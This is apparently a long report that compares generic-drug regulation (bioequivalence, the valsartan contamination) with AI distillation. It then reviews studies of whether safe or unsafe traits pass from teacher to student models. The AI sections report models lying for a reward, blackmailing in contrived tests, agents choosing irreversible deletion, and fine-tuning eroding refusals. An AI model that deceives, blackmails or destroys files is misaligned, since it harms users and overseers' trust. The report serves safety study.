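A generic medicine is a copy of a brand-name drug that other companies can sell once the originator's patents expire. A generic maker doesn't have to repeat the trials in which the originator showed that the drug works, whereas Boeing could learn from the Comet but still had to show that its own aircraft was safe. Generics make up about 90 per cent of American prescriptions (Desai, Sarpatwari and colleagues, *Comparative effectiveness of generic and brand-name medication use*, 2019). At that scale, copying without full understanding would have harmed a great many patients by now if it were usually dangerous.

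### The bargain of 1984

In the United States, this arrangement comes from the Hatch-Waxman Act, which President Reagan signed on 24 September 1984, according to FDA Law Blog's *Happy 40th Anniversary Hatch-Waxman!* (2024). The law gave followers a quicker route to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. It also gave them some protection from patent suits while they prepared their copies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* explains.

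In return, originators could extend their patents by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials and official review. *Summary of Federal Laws* adds that an extended patent must end within 14 years of the drug's approval. The originator has a period without competition, and the regulator can rely on evidence about the original when judging a copy.

### What the bioequivalence test measures

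A generic maker has to show that its product is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the same dose puts about the same amount of drug into the bloodstream at about the same rate. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy adults take one dose of the copy and one of the original, in random order and far enough apart for the first to leave the body. For each dose, staff take 12 to 18 blood samples, including one before the volunteer swallows it. From these they calculate the peak concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under a graph of concentration against time.

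For each measure, the maker divides the copy's average by the original's and calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. These limits are reciprocals, so if the copy gives 80 per cent of the original's exposure, the original gives 125 per cent of the copy's.

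Statisticians work with logarithms here, and for a simple study with two equal groups the interval is:

ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2/n)

The number of volunteers is n, s measures how much one person's results vary from dose to dose, and t is a standard multiplier that depends on n. With 24 volunteers whose results typically vary by 20 per cent, s is 0.198 and t is 1.717, which gives a margin of 0.098. If copy A gives 95 per cent of the original's exposure, the interval is centred on ln(0.95), which is −0.051, and runs from −0.149 to 0.047. Converted back into percentages, that is 86.1 to 104.8, so copy A passes on this measure. The table adds a second invented product, copy B, which delivers less of the drug.

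| Study | Volunteers | Average ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 24 | 95% | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
| Copy B | 24 | 87% | 78.9% to 96.0% | Fail |
| Copy B, larger study | 48 | 87% | 81.3% to 93.1% | Pass |

Copy B fails the first study although its average is well inside the limits, so it is misleading to say that a generic can differ from the original by 20 per cent. But the last row shows that the test allows a real difference of 13 per cent if the maker measures it precisely enough. FDA would also see the failed first study, because it requires applicants to submit failed studies of the same formulation. It recommends a stricter method for drugs where a small change in dose can do serious harm.

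The bioequivalence test is designed on the assumption that the original is safe and effective. It follows a small group of healthy people for a short time, so it would probably miss rare or slow-developing side effects. The laboratory measures the drug in their blood, not the other substances in the tablet. A copy can contain different inactive ingredients, which may affect its stability, absorption and toxicity, as *Bioequivalence, Drugs with Narrow Therapeutic Index and the Phenomenon of Biocreep* points out. The FDA has separate rules for impurities and factories, but a maker can pass the test even if no one on its staff knows how the drug could fail or cause harm.

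Sometimes the regulator supplies understanding that the follower lacks. Some drugs dissolve differently depending on how acidic the stomach is, so a patient who also takes medicine to reduce stomach acid may absorb too little. The originator may have worked for a long time to find a formulation that avoids this. A copy with different ingredients could match it in healthy volunteers and then fail in those patients. FDA's guidance therefore states that such a copy would generally need an extra study in which it is taken with a drug that changes stomach acidity. The follower doesn't need to know why the originator chose its formulation, because FDA has identified the risk and asks for a test that addresses it.

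### How patients fare on copies

A 2008 review of heart and blood-pressure drugs found 47 studies comparing generics with brand-name versions, 38 of them randomised trials. The two were clinically equivalent in all seven trials of beta-blockers, ten of the eleven trials of diuretics, five of the seven trials of calcium channel blockers, and all five trials of warfarin, a blood thinner that needs precise dosing. The pooled difference was close to zero, but it came from only 837 people, too few to reveal a rare harm. Even so, 23 of the 43 editorials in the review opposed switching patients to generics.

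Such doubts can distort a comparison, because people who expect a cheap copy to work badly may do worse on it. Desai and colleagues describe a trial in which every tablet was a placebo. Patients who switched from a "brand-name" placebo to a "generic" one of a different colour had more side effects, and their blood pressure fell less.

To get round this, Desai and colleagues studied authorised generics, which the brand's manufacturer or a licensee sells as generics. They are identical to the brand in content and appearance, but patients generally don't know they differ from other generics. The researchers used American insurance claims from 2003 to 2015 for eight drugs to match 2.26 million pairs of patients with similar characteristics, one on an authorised generic and the other on an ordinary one. They then compared outcomes such as heart attacks, fractures and psychiatric admissions. Twelve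 of the 16 comparisons showed no significant difference, three favoured the ordinary generic, and one favoured the authorised generic.

The direct comparison with brands shows why this design was useful. Patients who started on generic sertraline, an antidepressant, had a 7 per cent higher rate of psychiatric admission than those who started on the brand. But the rate was 11 per cent higher than the brand's for patients who started on the authorised generic, which is the same pill as the brand, so the cause must lie in the patients or their expectations rather than in a fault in the copy.

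The FDA funded this study, and FDA staff co-wrote it. The study also pooled all the ordinary generics of each drug, so one bad manufacturer could have gone unnoticed among many good ones.

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, looked for differences between manufacturers. According to Business Standard, they examined 2,443 generics from the United States and emerging economies, with India making about 93 per cent of those from emerging economies. They used labels to trace drugs to factories and compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body. Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events* reports that, among older generics, the Indian-made ones had a 54 per cent higher rate of serious adverse events than the American-made ones, after allowing for sales volume and other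 factors.

Ball, one of the co-authors, defended the method in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025). He argued that if two drugs have equivalent designs but different results, manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation. But matching the drugs does not make the patients who take them alike. The data are reports of harm submitted to FDA, which do not have to prove that the drug was responsible. Ball thinks flaws in the reports should be random and so could not create such a strong effect, but they would not be random if some sellers passed on complaints more diligently than others. Desai and colleagues had earlier criticised the same database for missing many events and making it hard to tell which version of a drug a patient took.

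The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 companies, replied that India and the United States apply the same approval standards and that Indian factories face far more scrutiny, Deccan Herald reports. The alliance has an obvious interest, and strict standards would not by themselves account for the 54 per cent figure. Gray, another co-author, said there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India have*.

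Both groups in this study made copies, so copying cannot explain the difference between them. If the difference is real, pressure to cut costs is a likely cause. Ball argues that buyers cannot tell a good generic from a bad one, so makers compete on price, and that the pressure to cut costs grows as a drug gets older.

Ball also described unpublished research on inspections in India, where the FDA usually gave factories weeks or months of notice. When inspectors arrived unannounced at the same factories, the odds of the worst grade rose by nearly 250 per cent. If 10 per cent of announced inspections had ended in that grade, about 28 per cent of unannounced ones would have. Conditions at the factories may have changed between visits, but a factory that does well only with time to prepare seems to know what inspectors want, which suggests that it lacks incentive more than knowledge.

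### How a cheaper process contaminated valsartan

The valsartan case has more to do with knowledge. Novartis, a Swiss company, developed this blood-pressure drug and sold it as Diovan. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient for many generic versions. In November 2011, Huahai approved a new process that used a different solvent to raise its yield and cut costs, according to FDA's later warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018). A generic must contain the same active molecule as the original, but its maker can choose how to produce it. Novartis's trials therefore could not show whether Huahai's new process was safe.

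Edney (2022) explains the chemistry in *‘Please pay attention’*. Manufacturers use sodium azide to build a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom in the valsartan molecule. They must then remove the leftover azide, which they can do by adding sodium nitrite. Huahai's new solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The nitrite was meant to make the drug safer and became dangerous only in combination with the solvent.

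Harney and Hirschler, of Reuters, report average contamination of 60 parts per million, or about 19 micrograms in the highest daily dose of 320 milligrams. A bioequivalence study would not have detected it, because the tablets still released the right amount of valsartan. Routine purity tests also missed it. The European body that sets manufacturing standards knew about the solvent when it approved the change, but did not expect or test for NDMA. Inspectors from Europe, the United States and China visited Huahai repeatedly without finding it. Gottlieb and Woodcock, in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*, explain that inspectors read the manufacturer's test records, so nobody looks for an impurity until someone recognises that it could form.

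A customer, Novartis, found the problem in June 2018 when it detected NDMA in the valsartan that its generics division, Sandoz, was buying from Huahai. Recalls began the next month, and more than 50 companies around the world soon withdrew products. By the end of August the American recall covered more than half of all valsartan products on the market. FDA stopped imports from the factory on 28 September and sent its warning letter on 29 November. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reports that FDA closed the letter in 2021.

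In the letter, FDA faulted Huahai for not properly assessing whether the new process could create impurities that damage DNA. Purity tests produce a graph with a peak for each substance, and FDA found that Huahai had dismissed an unexplained peak about where NDMA would appear as noise, although graphs from 2012 already showed a peak in the same area. After the recall, Huahai blamed the process with the new solvent, but FDA also found NDMA in batches made without that solvent.

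Huahai replied that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond normal industry practice. FDA disagreed, yet three months earlier Gottlieb and Woodcock, two of its most senior officials, had written that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. The two positions are compatible, because even if it may be unfair to expect Huahai to have predicted NDMA, a company that has just changed its process should identify an unexplained peak.

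Other warnings came from FDA inspectors, who recorded quality defects at Huahai in November 2016 and May 2017 (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*). FDA acknowledges in its *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation* that one of the 2017 findings was a failure to investigate unidentified impurities. But the tests involved would not normally have detected NDMA.

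Someone at Huahai may even have known that NDMA formed in its valsartan. Edney reports that in July 2017 a company scientist, Jinsheng Lin, emailed his supervisor and other managers about an impurity in a related drug. He compared it to the NDMA that "occurs in valsartan when quenched with sodium nitrite" and asked them to pay attention. He also pointed to another Chinese company's 2013 patent, which used a different chemical for the quenching step. Lawyers for patients suing Huahai call the email a smoking gun. Huahai's lawyer replied that the company could not have known from the email alone that a carcinogen would form in its valsartan, and that the translation was difficult.

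If the patients' lawyers are right, the failure had two stages. From 2011 Huahai did not understand enough to see what its change would do. By July 2017 one of its scientists did, but the company kept selling the drug for almost another year. An outsider who saw only the contaminated tablets could not have told whether anyone at the company understood the problem.

Two suppliers smaller than Huahai, Zhejiang Tianyu in China and a unit of Hetero in India, also found traces of NDMA in some of their valsartan. *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (Spinei, 2019), a presentation for the European Medicines Agency, lists several routes of contamination. Some raw materials contained nitrite, and manufacturers could contaminate a clean process by reusing solvents or sharing equipment. In some cases, European inspectors also found that a manufacturer knew too little about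 how its process had been developed.

The originators had no special protection from this danger, and they learned about it at roughly the same time as the followers, from the same accident. Edney notes that the brand-name heartburn drug Zantac left the market in 2020 because it contained NDMA, and that Pfizer found chemicals from the same family in some of its medicines. European regulators told companies to check all their chemically made medicines, and the FDA published a test for NDMA that any manufacturer could use.

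The risk to each patient was small. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of contaminated valsartan every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them. Spinei's worst-case estimate is about one in 3,400, for people exposed for longer and to a second impurity as well. An effect this small and slow to appear would be hard to detect in a study like that of Desai and colleagues, so their reassuring results do not rule out another case of contamination like valsartan's.

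### Heparin and Ranbaxy

Ignorance does not explain two other scandals that people often mention together with valsartan. In one of them, in 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, sickened hundreds of people and killed at least 81 Americans, according to Harney and Hirschler. Investigators found a cheap substance that the standard tests could not tell from real heparin. They never publicly established who had added it, but the likely motive was profit, and whoever did it probably understood the tests well enough to defeat them. The main American seller, Baxter, was an established company, not an inexperienced copier.

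In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, one of India's largest drug companies, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. The whistleblower Dinesh Thakur, whom Counterview (2025) credits with exposing the company's poor practices, had documented the false data for its managers before he went to FDA. More published science would not have helped Ranbaxy, because its staff knew the tests they reported had not taken place. The two cases called for tests that were harder to cheat and for stronger enforcement, whereas Huahai first needed someone to ask what its new solvent would do.

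### Which of these protections an AI model has

Most generics appear to be as safe as the originals because their makers have a measurable target, inspectors can visit their factories, and companies can recall bad batches. These safeguards can work even if some manufacturers lack the originator's understanding of the drug.

An AI follower can measure its model against many capability targets, but has no safety test comparable to bioequivalence. One could test whether the model refuses the same requests as the originator's, within some margin. This would be weaker evidence of safety than bioequivalence is, since the FDA trusts a brand-name drug because of large trials in patients, and no originator's AI model has been through an equivalent. Averages are also less reassuring for AI, because someone who wants help with a weapon may reword a request until the model complies, while patients don't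 search for a rare faulty tablet.

Government bodies such as UK AISI test finished models, which is more like measuring drug levels in blood than inspecting a factory. Inspectors would ask a developer what it changed in its latest training run, why, and what it did about any odd results, which is the kind of question Huahai could not answer well.

A developer that has kept a model's weights private can recall the model and replace it for everyone at once, which no drug company can do with tablets. Open-weight models can't be recalled, and nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded one. FDA, by contrast, could list the affected valsartan products and direct patients to alternatives.

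Even with a good recall system, nothing was done about valsartan for more than six years, until Sandoz, a customer with its own laboratory, examined it more closely. Companies that build on another developer's open weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, are in a similar position to Sandoz. They could find faults that the original developer never tested for, if they have the expertise and think the work is worth the expense.

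## Testing whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student model

AI researchers can train identical student models on the outputs of different teachers and attribute any consistent difference in behaviour to the teachers. Historians can't make a similar comparison by rerunning the Soviet bomb programme with an original design instead of the stolen one. These experiments bear directly on Anthropic's claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

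### What the student sees

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest way to distil a teacher uses only its text. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote, which means reducing this quantity:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and raising p to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69.

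A developer with fuller access can also use the teacher's scores, which are its probabilities for all the tokens it might have written. Suppose a teacher is 60 per cent likely to begin a reply with "First" and 40 per cent likely to begin with "Deleting". The scores show how close the choice was, which the developer couldn't tell from the text alone. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them.

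With all three methods, the student learns how the teacher behaves on the prompts that the developer chose. If none of those prompts asks for help with a nerve agent, the student gets no examples of the teacher refusing such a request. Filtering can then remove the refusals that do occur. Suppose a developer collects a million answers to programming problems and the teacher refuses one request in a thousand. The developer will probably run each program and keep only those that work. A refusal contains no working program, so this filter removes all 1,000 refusals, even if the developer didn't intend to remove them.

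DeepSeek's own models show that a student can inherit almost none of its teacher's censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts, mostly about Chinese politics, to which DeepSeek's R1 gave censored answers. DeepSeek had distilled six smaller models from R1 using about 800,000 examples, and none of the six censored its answers to more than 0.3 per cent of the same prompts.

The researchers then distilled a small Qwen model themselves, using 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5 per cent), while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. With only ten added examples, all ending in the same one-line refusal, the censorship rate was 98.5 per cent.

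Political censorship is convenient to study because it is easy to recognise, though it isn't a safety protection. If refusals of dangerous requests pass from teacher to student in the same way, a follower that wants them can get them with relatively few examples, at least for a narrow subject. Covering every way of asking for help with a weapon would take many more examples.

### How students lose refusals they already had

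A follower often starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, and distillation can damage those refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones by the same makers. They used both text and scores, with about 15,000 everyday instructions as training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so lower is safer. The chat format includes markers for the start of each speaker's turn, which the plain format omits.

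| Student | Before | Fine-tuned in chat format, no teacher | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

All three student models became easier to misuse, but training with a teacher only partly explains the change. The Qwen model's safety declined about as much after ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the Gemma model's failure rate rose from 16.0 to 51.4 per cent with a teacher and to 53.2 per cent without one. Further training of any kind seems to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a follower can weaken its model's safeguards even without copying another model.

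Adding refusals to the training data may not help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three student models safer by training them on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They could use only the text of the replies, because OpenAI does not reveal the scores o1-mini gives to possible next words. The teacher answered 3.1 per cent of the test prompts unsafely. After the training, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent and Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. Llama's rate rose by less, and that rise could be due to chance.

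Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright. An AI judge classified about a third of o1-mini's replies this way. Leaving them out reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students may have learned from o1-mini to discuss such subjects without learning to judge where to stop.

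### Learning a disposition from science homework

A disposition is a model's general tendency in its choices, such as avoiding harm even when this makes it do its task less well. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether student models acquire a disposition from lessons unrelated to safety. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people and another to avoid it, using 22 short scenarios that each ended in a decision.

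ManagerBench is a test in which a model running an operation must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided the risk in 56.3 per cent of cases, the unaltered model in 50.6 per cent, and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9 per cent. The three did about equally well on knowledge tests.

The teachers then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly, so all the students trained on the same questions, with only correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were three smaller models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

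The students learned their teacher's disposition towards harm along with the science. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. Granite did so in 51.5 and 28.1 per cent of cases. The Granite result is better evidence because Qwen2.5 comes from the same company as the teachers. The two teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the Granite students reproduced about three-quarters of the difference. The extra caution had a drawback, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher were also less willing to act when only property was at risk.

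To find out what passed on the disposition, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answers and noted where their next tokens differed. They differed at about 2 per cent of positions, often on ordinary words such as "rather" or "hold". Tang and Yen then trained new students with those positions masked, so that the students learned nothing from them. For comparison, they trained other students with an equal number of random positions masked.

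| Student | Positions masked | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Where teachers differ | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
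| Granite-4.1-8B | Where teachers differ | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Much of the disposition, but not all of it, passed through those few positions. It still passed when a different model rewrote the answers. It also passed, more weakly, through on-policy distillation, where the students were trained on the teachers' scores and never saw their text. In that test, Granite avoided harm in 42.5 per cent of cases when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and 33.4 per cent when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's.

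This weakens one argument for the pessimistic view. The transcripts that Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories collected probably contained few refusals, but answers about coding might still have passed on some of Claude's caution. Nobody has published a test of this with Claude as the teacher, and students as large as Kimi K3 may behave differently from the small ones tested here.

The effect also depends on the models. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the teacher, the transfer was weaker, and Granite showed almost none. They did not isolate the cause, but a smaller contrast between teachers does not explain it, because the two Mistral teachers were about 27 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen ones.

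The students' refusals also did not follow their dispositions in any consistent way. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher failed on 7 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 9 per cent for the student of the unaltered teacher. But the teachers refused harmful requests about equally often, so there was no difference in refusals to pass on. The result shows that a model's disposition can change without changing its refusals, but it does not rule out refusals passing from teacher to student through harmless data.

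In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teacher models' refusals by varying amounts and trained student models only on harmless material. Their results suggest that the weakness can pass to the students, though how much the teacher's refusals had to be weakened first depended on the model.

### Traits hidden in numbers

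A student model can learn a trait even from numbers its teacher generates, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second copy, trained only on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

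Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made its replies hostile in unrelated conversations, and then had it solve school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and any sign of hostility, and trained the student on what remained. About 8 per cent of the student's replies to neutral prompts were still hostile or otherwise misaligned, compared with under 1 per cent in the control groups.

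With numbers, this worked only if the teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share their starting weights, could pass animal preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 could not. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. In simplified form, suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs change by roughly JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is:

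Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, training the student to imitate the teacher on any material moves it toward the teacher or, at worst, neither toward nor away from it. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights can then have quite different effects.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, which uses less computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 per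 cent with an empty one.

Many distillation experiments, including those by Budathoki, Zhang and their colleagues, use LoRA, whereas a large developer may well train all of a model's weights. Subliminal learning is more of a concern for a company distilling its own models than for one copying a rival's, because the rival's model probably started from different weights. Tang and Yen's results across companies therefore need another explanation, possibly that word choices in ordinary prose have meanings that any model can pick up, whereas strings of digits do not.

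### Unsafe habits in agents

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on files and accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to delete things when it could have archived or suspended them. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained student models on the rest.

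The test tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file. A student built on the same Llama model chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The teacher's habit does not explain the whole increase, since a control student, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions, still chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials. In a more realistic test, where the agent could look around before acting and its commands took effect, 33.9 per cent of the student's runs ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2 per cent of the control student's.

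Transfer between model families was weaker. Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5 per cent of trials on average, compared with 16.2 per cent for Qwen without the training. The three training runs varied widely, at 35.4, 3.6 and 37.4 per cent, so one student ended up safer than the model it started from.

Similar effects appear in a leading developer's training. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares the training of Google's Gemini with that of Olmo. It traces Gemini's confusion about the date and its blackmail in a contrived test largely to the teacher model that supplied its training examples. Filtering out bad examples worked poorly there too.

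### When censorship did not pass on

The San Francisco company CTGT reported the opposite result for Chinese censorship. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about finance, then compared the models' answers to 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, reports that the teacher's scores differed by about 45 points between Chinese and foreign subjects in the main political group. Every student was within one point of the model it started from.

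Tang and Yen's students also learned from unrelated material, so readers of the post were too quick to object that CTGT's result was obvious because its training material was all about finance and never mentioned sensitive Chinese subjects. The small amount of data is a better objection. One reader quoted a passage from the company's write-up that puts the number of training prompts at only 220. Semafor adds that CTGT tested a single pairing of models and did not try general safety prompts. A student can also carry a trait without showing it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) warns that a trait may remain detectable inside a model on prompts where the model's behaviour gives no sign of it.

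In July, *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reported the opposite result with broader material. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively lied in about 44 per cent of cases on a test about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also answered 20,000 everyday prompts, and a filter removed the four it flagged as sensitive about China. After Conmy trained a small Llama model on the remaining answers, that model denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in the test, up from 1 per cent before training.

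The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Conmy used far more data on far more subjects. The Llama student had also never been trained as an assistant, so it had to learn its whole way of answering from Qwen, whereas gpt-oss already had its own. Follow-up work suggests that general political content in the everyday prompts may be responsible, in which case the material was more related than it looked.

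Conmy also found that transfer can depend on the student. In a test scenario, a Gemma teacher model blackmailed someone almost every time. The blackmail rate of one student, an Nvidia Nemotron model, rose from about 5 to 26 per cent. Another student of the same teacher, a Qwen model, never or almost never blackmailed anyone.

### Lying in released models

These experiments used small student models, and few resemble a commercial follower's whole training process. In July 2026 researchers ran what they called an identity-swap experiment on seven finished models, to see whether a model would behave differently if its system prompt named it as Claude. Five scenarios offered the model a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asked the model whether it had finished summarising a 50-page document it had never received, and said only candidates who answered yes would get the job.

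With no system prompt, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lied in 63 to 69 per cent of trials. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lied in about 1 per cent, close to the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. US agencies accuse both Chinese firms of distilling American models, so the accusation alone does not reliably predict how honest a model will be. Some models from developers that are not followers also lied often. Meta's Llama 3.3 lied in 74 per cent of trials and Google's Gemma 3 in 87 per cent.

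GLM's figure may not reflect ordinary use, because people seldom use a model without a system prompt. Adding only the date cut its rate of lying to 43 per cent. Telling it that it was Claude cut the rate to 22 per cent, but telling it that it was ChatGPT, GLM or a helpful assistant had a similar effect, with rates between 20 and 40 per cent. The name Claude therefore did not seem to trigger any special honesty copied from Claude. The prompt mattered much less for Kimi, which hardly ever lied under any identity.

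The scenarios were also artificial. Each lasted one turn, the stakes were fictional and the incentive to lie was obvious, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave during a long task or whether it would help someone make a weapon. The researchers reached the models through online services, which companies can change without notice. On 17 July Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten trials, but three days later it had stopped.

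The experiment's main limitation is that it can't show whether Moonshot directly trained Kimi to be honest or Kimi absorbed honesty from Claude's answers. The researchers looked for traces of Claude's style and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88 per cent of its answers with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11 per cent for Kimi and none for GPT-5.2. The difference between Claude and Kimi is weak evidence against wholesale copying, but Tang and Yen found that a disposition can survive when another model rewrites the teacher's answers, so Kimi could have absorbed Claude's honesty without its style.

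### Similar values from shared data

Models may also resemble each other because they were trained on much of the same internet text, including a growing amount written by other models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

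The Chinese government requires the country's models to embed socialist values, so the developers probably did not intend this result. Shared training data and distillation from American models are both plausible causes, and the surveys cannot distinguish between them. An assessor who finds that a follower's model has the same values as Claude should first check whether models with no known connection to Claude also have them.

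Similar answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of similar behaviour. In the identity-swap experiment, Kimi K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight personality measures. GLM-5.2 matched Claude almost as well, but it lied in most of the trials that had no system prompt.

### Judging dispositions, refusals and know-why separately

Training can change a model's disposition without changing its refusals, so an assessor who tests only refusals can miss the change. Tang and Yen further trained the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher on pairs of better and worse choices in dilemmas like those in ManagerBench. Its harm avoidance rose from 28.1 to 55.0 per cent, but its failures on HarmBench fell only from 7 to 6 per cent. A more general form of safety training improved both. Similarly, Dang and colleagues' agents became much more destructive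 in ambiguous cases but usually still obeyed an explicit instruction not to delete.

The experiments show why a follower needs know-why, although they do not measure it because they train models, not people. Tang and Yen also tried the most obvious remedy, fine-tuning the student models on answers from a safety dataset. The Granite student's harm avoidance fell to 4.1 per cent, and its failures on HarmBench rose to 61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' student models also became less safe after training on mostly safe answers. A follower could copy either procedure, record that it had done its safety training, and release a more dangerous model than it started with.

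Repairing an inherited trait also depends on knowing what to look for. Conmy cut the Llama student's false denials to about 5 per cent by adding 660 questions about China with honest answers, but someone first had to think of testing for the denials. The blackmail was harder to trace, though earlier work had connected it to role-play prompts. Deleting those prompts made no difference, but having a better-behaved model answer them cut the blackmail rate from about 26 to 9 per cent.

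## Testing the safeguards of models that followers have released

Distillation experiments use small student models, so finding out how well Kimi or GLM resists misuse requires testing those models directly. Since 2025, American and British government testers have published results for several Chinese models. Some tests reveal more than others about what the developers understand.

### How testers probe a safeguard

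The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the methods used in detail.

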